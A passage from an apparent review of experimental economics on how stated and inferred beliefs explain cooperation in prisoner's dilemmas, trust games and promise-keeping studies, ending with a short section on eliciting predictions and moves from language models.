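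Slight optimism about a partner can prolong cooperation. Suppose both players have cooperated for the first five rounds of an eight-round game, and one is sure that her partner will also cooperate in round six. If she defects in round six, she earns 63 + 39 + 39 = 141 points over the last three rounds. If she waits until round seven, she expects 129 points plus 24 times the probability she assigns to his cooperating in that round. Waiting is better if that probability is above one half, so an error of 10 percentage points in her belief can change when she defects.

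### How well the strategies fit the beliefs

Aoyagi and colleagues find that most groups played the best or nearly the best strategy available given their beliefs. The published version, *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2024), retains this conclusion. In the estimates for the eight-round version, people who defected from round six were almost certain that their partners would defect from round seven, and the most profitable reply is to defect one round before the partner. Given their stated beliefs, people who defected from round seven could expect about 398 points, compared with 396 if they had started a round earlier. People who waited until round eight could have gained about 10 points by defecting one round sooner.

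In the version with no known end, players who always defected expected everyone else to do the same, so defecting was their best reply. In the eight-round version, players who always defected expected about three quarters of their partners to start by cooperating and stop only after a defection or near the end. Against such partners, cooperating for five rounds and then defecting earns 396 points, while defecting from the start earns 336, so pessimism does not explain why these players defected. They may have been unwilling to cooperate, or they may have followed the textbook argument for defecting without considering whether others would follow it too.

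Both groups are small, with about 19 people in the eight-round version and 14 in the other. The second group's reports also fitted the model worst of all, and these people repeatedly saw most of their partners cooperate in the first round of a match. Participants stated their beliefs just after choosing, so some of the apparent pessimism may have been an excuse for their choices.

### Asking about strategies directly

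*Beliefs, learning, and personality in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Gill and Rosokha, 2020) avoided the estimation by having 394 participants choose among ten strategies and asking them what share of the others would choose each one. Participants first practised against themselves and tried out pairs of strategies. They then played 25 matches with changing partners, in which the computer carried out the chosen strategies and each round had a 75 percent chance of being followed by another. Participants stated their beliefs in the first and last match, after choosing a strategy, and were paid for them under a quadratic scoring rule.

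Average beliefs in the first match were already fairly close to the strategies people chose, although the largest group of participants with similar beliefs considered all ten strategies almost equally likely. Most people chose a strategy that did well given their beliefs, as in Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment. First-match beliefs predicted cooperation throughout the session, and beliefs became more accurate with experience.

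The participants also filled in a short survey on how much they trust other people. Those who scored high on trust cooperated more on average, and by the last match they were more optimistic about others' cooperation. But Gill and Rosokha found no evidence that trust predicted either beliefs or behaviour in the first match. The difference emerged as people played, with trusting participants reacting more strongly to cooperative partners and distrustful participants reacting more strongly to uncooperative ones.

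Gill and Rosokha infer that trust affects cooperation through beliefs. The timing supports this inference, since a lasting taste for cooperation should have shown up in the first match too. But they measured beliefs only twice and did not assign trust experimentally, so a trait correlated with trust could be responsible. If they are right, two people who start with the same expectations and meet similar partners can end up with different degrees of pessimism.

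Gill and Rosokha measured every participant's beliefs, including those formed before anyone had met a partner, but participants had to think in terms of ten ready-made strategies, which they might not have done on their own. Aoyagi and colleagues let people play naturally but could estimate beliefs only for groups of experienced players.

### What a defection means when the game continues

Repetition gives players reasons to defect other than unwillingness to cooperate and pessimism about others, and it also makes cooperation harder to interpret. Even a selfish player will cooperate if she wants to keep a profitable relationship going, so early cooperation is weak evidence about her preferences.

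A player may defect to punish. Players using the grim strategy do so for the rest of the match, even if they expect the partner to return to cooperation. In Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment, players who cooperated in round one while the partner defected lowered their estimate of the chance that the partner would cooperate by more than 40 points. If such a player then defects, she may be protecting herself from a second loss or retaliating for the first. Her stated belief can help separate the two motives, because a player who reports a 0.9 chance of cooperation and still defects is not protecting herself. But predictions are least reliable at these moments. In the version with no known end, only 29 percent of players who had just been exploited could correctly say whether the partner's cooperation was now unlikely, uncertain or likely.

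A player may also defect because the end is near. Round eight of an eight-round match is a one-shot dilemma, and a player who is willing to cooperate may have good reason to be pessimistic there. With these payoffs, the inequity-averse player from the first section, who puts a weight of 0.6 on being ahead and on being behind, cooperates in the last round only if her belief that the other player will cooperate is above about 0.77. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, the average belief was below 0.6. With that belief she would defect, as a selfish player would.

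A player who defects in round six may be trying to defect before her partner does. She can put the probability that her partner will cooperate in that round close to 1 and still fear a defection in round seven. To detect that fear, researchers have to ask about later rounds or about the partner's whole strategy.

### When to ask and when to infer

Stated beliefs are preferable when the partner's past moves are a poor guide to the next one, as in the first round, just after a surprising defection or shortly before a known end. They are also preferable whenever the aim is to tell pessimism from unwillingness to cooperate. Beliefs estimated from a player's choices already depend on an assumption about what she wants, so using them to find out what she wants is circular. Researchers can reduce the circularity by fixing γ in advance and calculating beliefs from the partner's moves alone, but this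 assumes that the same γ suits every player.

Inferred beliefs are the better choice when asking players for their beliefs is likely to change play, as it did for Rutström and Wilcox's row players, or when the experiment ended without anyone asking. They work best in long games without a known end, where partners behave steadily and the history contains most of what a player could know. They can also help check stated beliefs. If a player's stated beliefs swing almost at random while a simple average of her partner's past moves predicts her choices well, she probably did not act on the beliefs she stated.

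In a repeated dilemma, the best design probably combines stated and inferred beliefs. Researchers can start asking about beliefs only after several matches, as Aoyagi and colleagues did, and use the rounds without questions to check whether play changes once the questions begin. Questions about the other player's individual moves are enough to interpret a defection in the last round. To interpret earlier defections, researchers also need to know the player's beliefs about the other's strategy, which they can ask for directly or reconstruct from her predictions of individual moves.

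## The trust game and pessimism about strangers

A player who meets a stranger has no past moves to judge by, so she has to rely on her opinion of people in general. In the trust game, that opinion is usually too low, as the psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning showed in two studies in 2009. Their participants also invested far more often than such a low opinion would justify, which is harder to explain.

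### What investors expected and what trustees did

In the first study, each investor could keep $5 or give all of it to an anonymous trustee. If the investor gave it, the experimenters increased it to $20, and the trustee either returned $10 or kept everything. The second study worked the same way with €7.50. Investors also estimated how many trustees would return money. Finally, they named the lowest chance of winning at which they would bet the same stake in a lottery that doubled it or lost it.

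Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, a later review of their group's work, give the results.

| | Study 1 ($5) | Study 2 (€7.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of trustees returning money | 45% | 59% |
| Actual share | 79% | 90% |
| Chance of winning demanded in the lottery | 62% | 75% |
| Investors whose estimate met their own demand | 30% | 30% |
| Investors who gave the money | 64% | 56% |

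Investing $5 in the first study earned $7.90 on average, though the average estimate implied only $4.50. People who kept their money therefore earned less on average than those who invested. Most people invested even though they would have refused a lottery with the odds they expected. Their willingness to trust partly offset their pessimism, so they earned more than they would have by following their own estimates. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, put the share who invested at about 70 percent, which would make that difference larger.

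Something other than carelessness pushed people towards investing. If 30 percent should have invested and some people chose at random, the share investing could have risen to 50 percent at most, the rate if everyone had flipped a coin.

### Why people invest against their own estimates

Inequity aversion fails as an explanation. An investor who keeps her $5 is 5 ahead of the trustee, but if she invests and he keeps everything, she is 20 behind. If she puts the same weight w on both, Fehr and Schmidt's model has her invest only if she believes the chance of a return is at least

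(5 + 15w)/(10 + 20w).

This is 50 percent for a selfish investor and 64 percent when w is 0.6, so fairness of this kind makes her *more* demanding.

A little altruism would be enough to explain the result, but Fetchenhauer and Dunning describe an experiment in which helping someone else had almost no effect on people's willingness to bet. In theory, a risk-neutral investor who expects a 45 percent chance of a return should invest if she values the trustee's money at just 4 percent of her own, because the trustee gains so much. In the experiment, which used a stake of €5, 57 percent invested when the choice was whether to trust a person, and participants put the chance of a return at 53 percent on average. Only 25 percent would bet the same stake on a coin flip. When the coin flip also paid another participant what a trustee would have received, 28 percent took the bet.

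Dunning and colleagues think people feel obliged to trust, because keeping the money would insult the trustee's character. In one of their studies, some trustees had to flip a coin instead of deciding. This slightly improved the investor's odds, but the share who invested fell from 67 to 44 percent. In another study, 41 percent of those who invested said they did not want to or were ambivalent about it, while 18 percent said they should not or were ambivalent about whether they should. How tense or guilty people expected to feel about keeping the money explained 13 percent of the variation in their choices, and the return they expected explained 9 percent. Neither figure is large, and people may describe their feelings in a way that suits the choice they have made.

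The obligation also seems to depend on how the game looks. In two unpublished studies, 218 students played a trust game and a simultaneous game with the same payoffs, which Dunning and colleagues call a prisoner's dilemma. (It was not quite one, since a player who expected cooperation earned more by cooperating.)

| | Trust game | Simultaneous game |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cooperation from the partner | 44% and 49% | 39% and 34% |
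| Trusted or cooperated | 63% and 56% | 31% and 36% |

Expectations fell by 5 and 15 points between the games, while behaviour fell by 32 and 20 points. Online respondents compared the simultaneous game to poker and the trust game to doing someone a favour.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser reached the opposite conclusion in 2004. Their participants named the lowest chance of a good outcome at which they would take a risk. They required 54 percent in a trust game, where the outcome depended on a partner's trustworthiness, but only 37 percent in a lottery with the same payoffs. Bohnet and Zeckhauser called this betrayal aversion, since losing money to a person may feel worse than losing it to chance. Fetchenhauer and Dunning reply that stating a condition in advance does not mean distrusting anybody in particular. In one of their experiments, more than 60 percent of participants invested when the experimenters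 had already assigned them a trustee, but only about 35 percent did when the assignment would follow the decision.

Two later laboratory studies with 841 participants support them. *Trust versus Rationality* cites this work as evidence that fear of betrayal does not predict trust. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* reports that people risked more in trust games than in lotteries with the same perceived odds.

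Investing is therefore poor evidence that someone expects to be repaid. A researcher who inferred beliefs from choices, as in the repeated games, would conclude that most of these investors expected their money back.

### One-sided feedback

In *Trust as a personal resource*, Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues attribute the pessimism to uneven feedback. People usually find out when they have trusted the wrong person, but almost never learn that someone they refused to trust would have repaid them.

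Suppose 80 percent of trustees return the money, and each of two investors invests only if she believes at least half do. One starts out believing that 40 percent do and the other 60 percent, each as firmly as if she had already observed ten people. Each updates her estimate by adding the trustees she meets to those ten, and exactly 80 percent of the trustees she meets return the money.

| | Starts at 40% | Starts at 60% | Average |
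|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 trustees, one-sided feedback | 40% | 73% | 57% |
| After 100 trustees, one-sided feedback | 40% | 78% | 59% |
| After 20 trustees, full feedback | 67% | 73% | 70% |
| After 100 trustees, full feedback | 76% | 78% | 77% |

With one-sided feedback, the pessimist never invests, so she would still say 40 percent after a thousand trustees. If only 30 percent of trustees returned the money, the investor who started at 60 percent would be down to 45 percent after ten of them and would stop investing. Feedback therefore corrects only excessive optimism, so the average estimate stays too low.

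In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested the idea by supplying the missing feedback. Participants watched 56 short videos of people who had played as trustees and decided whether to invest in each person. One group received no feedback, a second learned what a trustee had done only after investing in that person, and a third learned it every time. According to PsyBlog's summary of the study, *The Trust Gap*, the 120 participants played for stakes of €7.50 and expected 52 percent of the trustees to return money, but 80 percent did. With full feedback, the estimate rose to 71 percent, and participants invested 70.1 percent of the time. The other two groups stayed pessimistic.

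Participants underestimated the trustees whether or not they were paid for accurate estimates, so the payment rule did not cause the pessimism. Fetchenhauer and colleagues later wrote that full feedback made the bias vanish. That slightly overstates the result, since 71 percent is still nine points too low and the original abstract describes only a reduction.

The group with one-sided feedback is the puzzling one. If people invest as readily as they did in 2009, they should see plenty of trustees who repay them. Perhaps they credit the repayments to their own judgement in choosing whom to trust. An investor who picks 28 of the 56 people and gets money back from 80 percent of them can still believe that only 52 percent are trustworthy overall, if she thinks only 24 percent of those she rejected would have repaid her. Since nothing she sees contradicts this, one-sided feedback can preserve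 pessimism even among people who trust often.

The experiment is better evidence about why the error persists than about where it comes from, because participants were already pessimistic when they arrived. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* mentions a rival explanation, error management theory, which holds that people underestimate others to avoid harmful mistakes. The trust game gives no reason for such caution, because wrongly investing and wrongly keeping the money each cost $5. People would have to bring the habit from situations in which betrayal does more harm than a missed opportunity.

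### Lost wallets and climate action

Pessimism about strangers also appears outside the laboratory. The *World Happiness Report 2025* (Wellbeing Research Centre, 2025) describes the 2019 World Risk Poll, which asked people how likely they were to get a lost wallet back if a neighbour, a stranger or a police officer found it. The report puts actual return rates at around twice what people expect. The Nordic countries rank among the highest for both expected and actual returns, so people seem to have some idea of how honest their own society is, even though their estimates are too low.

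A lost wallet is a good test of beliefs about trustworthiness because the finder, like a trustee, can keep the money. But comparing expected and actual return rates is less exact here than in the laboratory, because the actual rate depends on who finds the wallet and where, and survey respondents may have had a different finder in mind.

One-sided feedback also works differently here. People who lose a wallet learn whether it comes back, however pessimistic they were, but not whether anybody found it. If they assume that a finder kept every wallet that doesn't come back, they will underestimate how honest finders are.

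*Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of these, 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change. They also estimated how many others in their country would say the same. According to Our World in Data, the average estimate was 43 percent, and people underestimated the true share in every country. Andre and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance, meaning that people misjudge what most others think.

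Saying yes to a survey costs nothing, whereas a trustee who returns $10 gives up $10. If more than 38 percent of those who said yes would not pay, 43 percent would be about right, or even too high, as a forecast of behaviour. But respondents were predicting other people's answers, and for that 43 percent was clearly too low.

### When the error is pessimistic

Players are not always pessimistic about others. Players in the Zurich public goods experiment overestimated how much others gave, and players in eight-round prisoner's dilemmas underestimated how many others used uncooperative strategies.

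The level of cooperation seems to matter most. The table's figure for the sequential dilemma is the average guess of the 60 students in Blanco and colleagues' experiment who predicted second movers' choices.

| Setting | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, $5 | 45% | 79% |
| Trust game, €7.50 | 59% | 90% |
| Sequential prisoner's dilemma, second movers | 51% | 53% |
| Giving 1 percent of income for the climate | 43% | 69% |

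Expectations range from 43 to 59 percent, while the actual figures range from 53 to 90 percent. People who know little about the others may guess near the middle, which is too low where most people cooperate and too high where few do. Players in Aoyagi and colleagues' repeated dilemmas made both errors, depending on the round.

Guessing near the middle can't explain every error in people's beliefs. Uncooperative strategies were uncommon in the eight-round dilemmas, so poorly informed guesses would have overestimated how common they were, but players underestimated it. Beliefs lagged behind behaviour there, as in the Zurich experiment. When cooperation is declining, people who learn from the past will be too optimistic, whatever the level of cooperation.

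An investor who keeps her money learns nothing about her trustee, so any pessimism she has goes untested. A public goods player, by contrast, learns her group's total contribution every round, even if she gave nothing.

Some of the pessimism may also depend on the return rate used as the benchmark. Dunning and colleagues report that complete privacy does not reduce trust but does make trustees return money less often. In the 2011 experiment, where trustees decided in private and used code numbers, only 62 percent returned money. By that benchmark, the first study's average estimate of 45 percent would be 17 points too low instead of 34. Still, Fetchenhauer and colleagues found an underestimate of at least 15 percent in all 51 seminars they held with senior bank executives, so some gap is very reliable in this game.

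### What correcting beliefs can change

If pessimism keeps people from cooperating, correcting it should increase cooperation. Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested this in 2011 with the $5 game. They sorted trustees who had already decided into two groups, one in which 80 percent had returned the money and one in which 46 percent had. This let them truthfully tell 75 Cornell students their chance of meeting a trustworthy partner. Each student chose whether to trust a partner with $5 and whether to bet $5 in a lottery with the same odds, knowing that only one of the two choices would count.

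| Chance of doubling the money | Invested in the trustee | Bet on the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 54.3% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 70.0% | 77.5% |

Better odds raised betting by 49 points but investment by only 16, and the increase in investment could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Because the groups were small, the true effect on investment could be anywhere from slightly negative to 37 points. The comparison with the lottery is clearer. It suggests that better information about trustees raises investment less than you might hope given how trustworthy they actually are, because many pessimists already invest.

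At 80 percent odds, 12 of the 40 students still kept their money. Pessimism can't be the reason, because they knew the odds. Caution can't explain most of these refusals either, since nine of the 12 took the lottery on the same terms. Those nine may have feared betrayal or not cared to benefit a stranger. Without stating the odds and offering the lottery, a researcher would have found it hard to tell them from the pessimists.

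In a cooperation game, the effect of correcting players' pessimism about others depends on who the players are, and it lasts only if they then see the cooperation they were told about. Suppose players in the Zurich public goods game expect the others to give 43 percent of their tokens, or 8.6, and then learn that the true figure is 69 percent, or 13.8. According to the average contribution table, their contributions would rise from 4.6 to 6.8 tokens. Free riders would add nothing, and most of the others would raise their contributions by less than their expectations rose. If contributions then averaged 6.8 tokens, the figure of 13.8 would no longer be true, and beliefs would start to fall again.

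Correcting pessimism could make some people less cooperative. The altruist from the first section would cooperate at a belief of 0.43 but defect at 0.69. The inequity-averse player, who cooperates only at beliefs above 0.8, would defect at both. Where people are too optimistic, as in the later rounds of a public goods game, correcting their beliefs would lead conditional cooperators to give less.

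## Promises, guilt and beliefs about what others expect

A trustee who holds the investor's money doesn't have to predict what he will do, so pessimism about him cannot explain why she keeps it. Her choice may still depend on her second-order belief, which is her belief about what he expects. She may repay him to avoid letting him down if she thinks he is counting on it, but keep the money without much regret if she thinks he doesn't expect any of it back.

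If people cooperate partly to avoid disappointing others, the strategy method is a flawed test of their willingness to cooperate. Each row of a contribution table specifies how much the others give, but the player must still guess how much they expect her to give. A player who would contribute more if she thought others expected it may enter low amounts only because she assumes they expect little.

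### The price of letting someone down

In the simplest model of this motive, guilt aversion, a player's utility is

her own payoff − γ × max(0, E − x),

where E is what she thinks the other player expects to receive and x is what he receives if she makes a given choice. Her guilt weight, γ, is the number of dollars she would pay to spare him one dollar of disappointment.

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) tested the idea with a trust game in *Promises and Partnership*. If the investor stays out, both players get $5. If he goes in, the trustee can either take $14 and leave him nothing or roll a die. If she rolls, she gets $10 and he gets $12, except that he gets nothing if the die shows a one. An investor who gets nothing therefore can't tell whether the trustee took the money or rolled a one.

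He earns $10 on average if she rolls. Let τ be the probability of rolling that she thinks he has in mind, so that in her view he expects 10τ dollars. If she takes the $14, he falls short by that whole amount and her utility is 14 − 10γτ. Rolling is worth 10 to her, so she rolls when

τ > 0.4/γ.

| Guilt weight γ | Rolls if she thinks he puts the chance above |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | never rolls |
| 0.5 | 80% |
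| 0.8 | 50% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 20% |

Two trustees who both have a guilt weight of 0.8 make different choices if one thinks the investor puts the chance that he will cooperate at 40 percent and the other thinks 60 percent. Their preferences are identical, and each knows what he himself will do.

### Promises in Santa Barbara

Charness and Dufwenberg ran the game with 460 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who played once in anonymous pairs. In some sessions the trustee could first send the investor a free-form handwritten message. Each trustee decided whether to roll without knowing whether her investor had gone in.

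The experimenters first mentioned guesses after they had collected all the choices. Investors then guessed what share of trustees had rolled, and trustees guessed the average guess of the investors who had gone in. Anyone within five percentage points of the right answer won $5. This payment rule is easy to explain, but it rewards subjects for picking the most likely ten-point range rather than the average of their beliefs. The trustees' guesses were also about investors in general, whereas a trustee's guilt depends on what her own investor expects, and he may have just read her promise.

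| Treatment with $5 for staying out | Investors who went in | Trustees who rolled | Second-order belief, rollers | Second-order belief, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 56% | 44% | 54% | 40% |
| Trustee could write | 74% | 67% | 73% | 45% |
| Investor could write | 67% | 39% | 70% | 50% |

When staying out paid each player $7, messages from trustees also raised the share who rolled from 25 to 49 percent. In every treatment, trustees who rolled thought investors expected more of them, as guilt aversion predicts. Models in which people care only about how payoffs are distributed cannot explain the effect of messages, because messages don't change payoffs.

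The theory fits less well with the effect of messages from investors. These raised trustees' average second-order belief from 46 to about 58 percent, yet slightly fewer trustees rolled. With about 45 trustees in each group, the experiment could have missed a real increase of 10 points in the share who rolled, so this is only weak evidence against the theory.

Promises raise a similar doubt. Charness and Dufwenberg sorted the trustees' messages by whether they stated an intention to roll. Of the trustees who promised, 79 percent rolled, compared with 33 percent of the rest, but the two groups' average second-order beliefs were much closer, at 63 and 55 percent. By the formula above, an eight-point rise in τ changes the choice only of trustees whose guilt weight lies between about 0.63 and 0.73. Nearly half of all trustees would have to fall in that range for the difference in beliefs to explain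 the difference in rolling. The average guess may understate how much a promise raised the expectations of the one investor who read it, and trustees who meant to roll anyway were probably more willing to promise. Even so, something besides the measured belief seems to have influenced the trustees' choices.

A plain dislike of lying is the obvious alternative to guilt as an explanation for why trustees keep promises. Charness and Dufwenberg argue against it with a regression in which trustees who could write messages did not roll significantly more often than trustees who could only read them, at the same second-order belief. But the estimates are very imprecise, and the point estimates imply that a trustee with a second-order belief of 60 was about 20 percentage points more likely to roll if she could write.

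### Did the choice come first?

A more basic objection is projection, which Charness and Dufwenberg concede their design can't rule out. A trustee who has decided to roll may assume that most trustees roll, and that investors know it. She will then report a high second-order belief even if she has never considered the investor's feelings.

Projection of this kind could produce the whole pattern. Under the uniform prior used earlier for cooperators and defectors, a trustee who rolls and one who doesn't differ by 33 points in the share of trustees they expect to roll. If both think investors guess correctly on average, their second-order beliefs also differ by 33 points, even if neither feels guilt. The gaps in the table are smaller, at 15 to 28 points. Asking more carefully wouldn't help separate projection from guilt, since both trustees are already reporting what they honestly believe.

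### Telling people what their partners expect

In *Testing Guilt Aversion*, a 2007 working paper published in a journal in 2010, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues avoided projection by asking recipients what they expected to get and showing each answer to the person about to decide. The pairs were random, so generous people were no more likely than selfish ones to see a high expectation. Recipients did not know that anyone would see their answers, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

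The first of the three experiments was a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. The second was a trust game in which the trustee received five times what the investor sent, and the third closely copied the Santa Barbara game without messages.

| Experiment | Pairs | Average expectation | Actual behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, Stockholm | 84 | 32% of the money | gave 24% | −0.075 |
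| Trust game, Bergen | 88 | 41% returned | returned 43% | 0.085 |
| Santa Barbara game, Bergen | 44 | 43% would roll | 61% rolled | −0.071 |

In the third experiment, trustees who rolled had seen expectations that averaged 42 percent, and trustees who didn't had seen expectations that averaged 46 percent. The corresponding figures in Santa Barbara were 54 percent for those who rolled and 40 percent for those who didn't. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that guilt aversion is unimportant in these games and that projection may explain the earlier findings.

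Each experiment alone is too small to show this, particularly the third, where the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.36 and 0.23. The pooled correlation across all three is −0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.14, which is consistent with a weak average effect but not a strong one.

### Guilt and the wish to surprise

An average effect near zero can hide people who react in opposite directions to others' expectations. Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner (2015), in *Surprising Gifts*, gave 191 dictators in Frankfurt 14 euros each to divide and asked them to choose a gift for each of 19 possible recipient expectations, in order to look for such people. The choice that matched the recipient's actual guess was carried out.

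Across all dictators, the result resembles the one from Stockholm. Dictators gave away 23 percent of the money on average, and the correlation between gifts and actual expectations was −0.017. But when Khalmetski and colleagues analyzed each dictator's 19 answers separately, they found a statistically significant relationship between gifts and expectations for 54 percent of dictators, against about 4 percent in simulations with random gifts. Of these dictators, 70 percent gave more to recipients who expected more, and 30 percent gave less.

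Guilt can't explain why anyone would give less to a more hopeful recipient. Khalmetski and colleagues add a second motive, the pleasure of exceeding expectations. The recipient in their model considers many amounts possible. If H is the probability she gave to amounts smaller than the gift, one more euro adds

αH + β(1 − H)

to the dictator's utility, where α is the weight on pleasant surprises and β the weight on disappointments. Higher expectations lower H. Take a dictator with an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.2. An extra euro is worth 0.52 to him if H is 0.8 and 0.32 if H is 0.3, so he is more generous to the pessimist. With the weights reversed, the values are 0.28 and 0.48, and the hopeful recipient gets more.

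The two groups' responses only partly offset each other. Among dictators whose gifts varied significantly with expectations, each extra euro expected raised the gift by 0.58 euros on average in the first group and lowered it by 0.53 euros in the second. If all other dictators ignored expectations, the average gift would rise by about 13 cents for each extra euro expected. An effect that small is hard to detect in 190 pairs when people differ so much in generosity.

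The format may have exaggerated these responses, because a person who fills in 19 gifts, one for each expectation, could conclude that the experimenter wants them to vary. But Ellingsen and colleagues' procedure may have reduced guilt. Their dictators knew that recipients were unaware that their expectations had been revealed, so a recipient might take a stingy gift for an honest misjudgement. Khalmetski and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, and dictators gave less when recipients did not know that the dictator had seen their guess. In two further experiments everyone knew who would learn what, and the main results held.

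The Frankfurt data also show how misleading a stated second-order belief can be. After choosing their 19 gifts, the dictators guessed, without payment, what recipients expected on average. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.44 with the gifts they had chosen for the level of expectation they guessed. When Khalmetski and colleagues instead paired dictators with recipients' real expectations in 10,000 random ways, the correlation averaged 0.10.

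### Keeping one's word to the person who heard it

None of these dictators had promised anything. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, asked whether people keep promises because the other person now expects it or because they gave their word. A promise normally creates both reasons, so he separated them by switching partners after the promise.

In the experiment, 192 students in Jena played eight rounds, each with a new partner. The two players exchanged short messages before a draw decided which of them would be the dictator. The dictator then faced the same choice as the trustee in the Santa Barbara experiment, with payoffs in euros. Before the choice, the computer gave half of the dictators a new recipient, who had exchanged messages with someone else. These dictators knew about the switch and could read the recipient's earlier conversation, but the recipients did not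 know they had been switched. Recipients who had received a promise before being switched therefore expected as much as those still paired with the person who had made the promise.

In Vanberg's experiment, recipients marked one of five boxes, ranging from certain that the dictator would roll to certain that she wouldn't. The dictator earned 50 cents if she correctly guessed which box the recipient had marked. Vanberg paid for these predictions only in rounds where the choices did not count for money, which removed any reason to hedge.

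| Dictator's situation | Second-order belief | Rolled |
|---|---|---|
| Promised this recipient | 0.80 | 73% |
| Promised someone else; recipient had another person's promise | 0.76 | 54% |
| Promised someone else; recipient had no promise | 0.62 | 52% |
| Made no promise; kept the same partner | 0.60 | 52% |

Beliefs hardly differ between the first two rows, but rolling drops by 19 points. People kept their own promises but felt little need to keep promises that others had made. Because partners were switched at random and recipients' expectations were practically the same, this is strong evidence that people prefer to keep their word.

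The evidence that expectations don't matter is weaker. Among all dictators with a new recipient, those whose recipient held a promise had second-order beliefs about 14 points higher than the others, and 54 percent of them rolled, compared with 53 percent of the others. In one of Vanberg's regressions, moving the belief from 0 to 1 raised the chance of rolling by 43 points, so a 14-point difference should raise it by about 6. The margin of error is at least 12 points, so the comparison can't distinguish an effect of 6 points from none.

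### Expectations that a promise created

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) point out in *Promises and expectations* that none of these tests linked a participant's own promise to the expectations that participant faced. Ellingsen and colleagues' participants made no promises, and Vanberg's switched dictators faced expectations that somebody else had raised. People might feel guilty only about disappointing expectations they have encouraged themselves.

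In one dictator game, the dictator writes to the recipient, who can then opt out, leaving each of them with $2. If the recipient stays in, a random device decides whether the dictator can give anything. Both players learn whether the device is reliable (a 5/6 chance that she can) or unreliable (a 1/6 chance), but only the dictator learns the outcome. If she can give, she chooses how fully to perform, which costs her up to $4 and gives the recipient up to $12.

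Suppose he trusts her promise to perform fully if she can. He then expects $10 with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. A dictator who merely keeps her word performs fully in both cases, and a selfish one never does. A dictator with a guilt weight of 0.6 does something else:

- with the reliable device, she performs three quarters, which gives him $9 and costs her $3, because the last dollar of disappointment isn't worth another dollar to her;
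- with the unreliable device, she performs one quarter, which gives him $3 and already exceeds his hopes.

She makes the same promise in both cases and is equally able to keep it if she chooses, so any difference must come from what she thinks he expects.

Dictators gave more with the reliable device, and the effect came mainly from those who had made a promise. Ederer and Stremitzer fitted a model to the choices and estimated that slightly less than half of the participants felt no guilt of this kind, while the rest varied widely in how much they felt. They call the motive conditional guilt aversion.

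One weakness is that every dictator chose for both devices, which may encourage people to treat them differently, as the 19 expectations in Frankfurt did. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer avoided this in *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation* (2019) by giving different people different versions of a written scenario. They also found that people want to avoid disappointing others, and more so when their own promise created the expectation. But people give up nothing by being considerate in a scenario, so the two studies are more convincing together than either is alone.

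### Reading a defection when expectations matter

The evidence supports a narrower role for guilt aversion than the Santa Barbara data first suggested. Some people give more to those who expect more, but between strangers the average effect is small, and a sizable minority gives less. Guilt aversion is stronger after a promise, although in Jena the promise itself changed behaviour much more than any measured expectation did.

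Stated second-order beliefs are therefore weaker evidence of what causes cooperation than stated first-order beliefs. When researchers shifted first-order beliefs exogenously, the estimated effect on cooperation was still at least half the ordinary estimate. When they told players what others expected of them, most of the correlation between second-order beliefs and cooperation disappeared. The difference makes sense because a player's first-order belief affects how much money she expects to earn, which nearly everyone cares about, while her second-order belief matters only if she minds disappointing people.

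For a researcher trying to identify unwilling players, the remaining risk is easy to calculate. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner who cooperates and gives her a probability τ of cooperating expects 3τ. If she defects he gets nothing, so she cooperates with him only if 3 exceeds 5 − 3γτ, or

τ > 2/(3γ).

With a guilt weight of 1, she cooperates only if she thinks he puts the chance that she will cooperate above 67 percent. If she thinks he puts it at 50 percent, she defects even when he is certain to cooperate, which would normally count as proof of unwillingness. Few players in an anonymous one-shot game are likely to be in this position, and the strategy method remains a reasonable test.

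In games with messages, a promise can make a player more willing to cooperate with the person who heard it, and can also lead that person to expect more cooperation. A contribution table that the player filled in before the conversation may therefore understate their willingness afterwards. Researchers should measure willingness after the messages and record who promised what to whom. They can also show some players their partner's stated expectation. If players who see a high expectation cooperate more than players who see a low one, beliefs about what a partner expects affect cooperation. If they don't, any correlation between cooperation and players' own guesses about their partner's expectations probably reflects the players' own intentions.

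## Whether a language model acts on the prediction it states

Researchers can ask a language model for a prediction and also observe the move it makes when nobody has asked for one, which they cannot do with a person. A model has no access to an earlier conversation unless someone includes it in the prompt, so researchers can ask for the prediction in one conversation and the move in another. The belief question then cannot influence the move, and the model cannot make up a prediction to justify the move. Researchers can also repeat both questions many times to estimate how likely each move is, whereas a person in a one-shot game gives them a single choice.

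It is harder to motivate a language model to report honestly, because scoring rules work only on a player who wants the prize, and there is little reason to assume that a model does. As a substitute for a prize, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, told several models that their estimates would be judged by squared error, the penalty behind the quadratic scoring rule. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as little as they did when the original question was repeated, while those of Llama-4 Scout changed much more. Stable answers need not be honest, though, because training can teach a model to state distorted probabilities.

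GPT-4's choice in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma also changed with the story around the game in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure versus contextual framing* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024). In a story about friends, GPT-4 cooperated, reasoning that it would have no later chance to repair its reputation, whereas economists usually expect a single encounter to encourage defection. A prediction that a model states under one story is therefore weak evidence about its move under another.

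When developers publish a model's weights, researchers can read its activations, the numbers the network computes to produce its next word.

### GPT-4 and a partner who took turns

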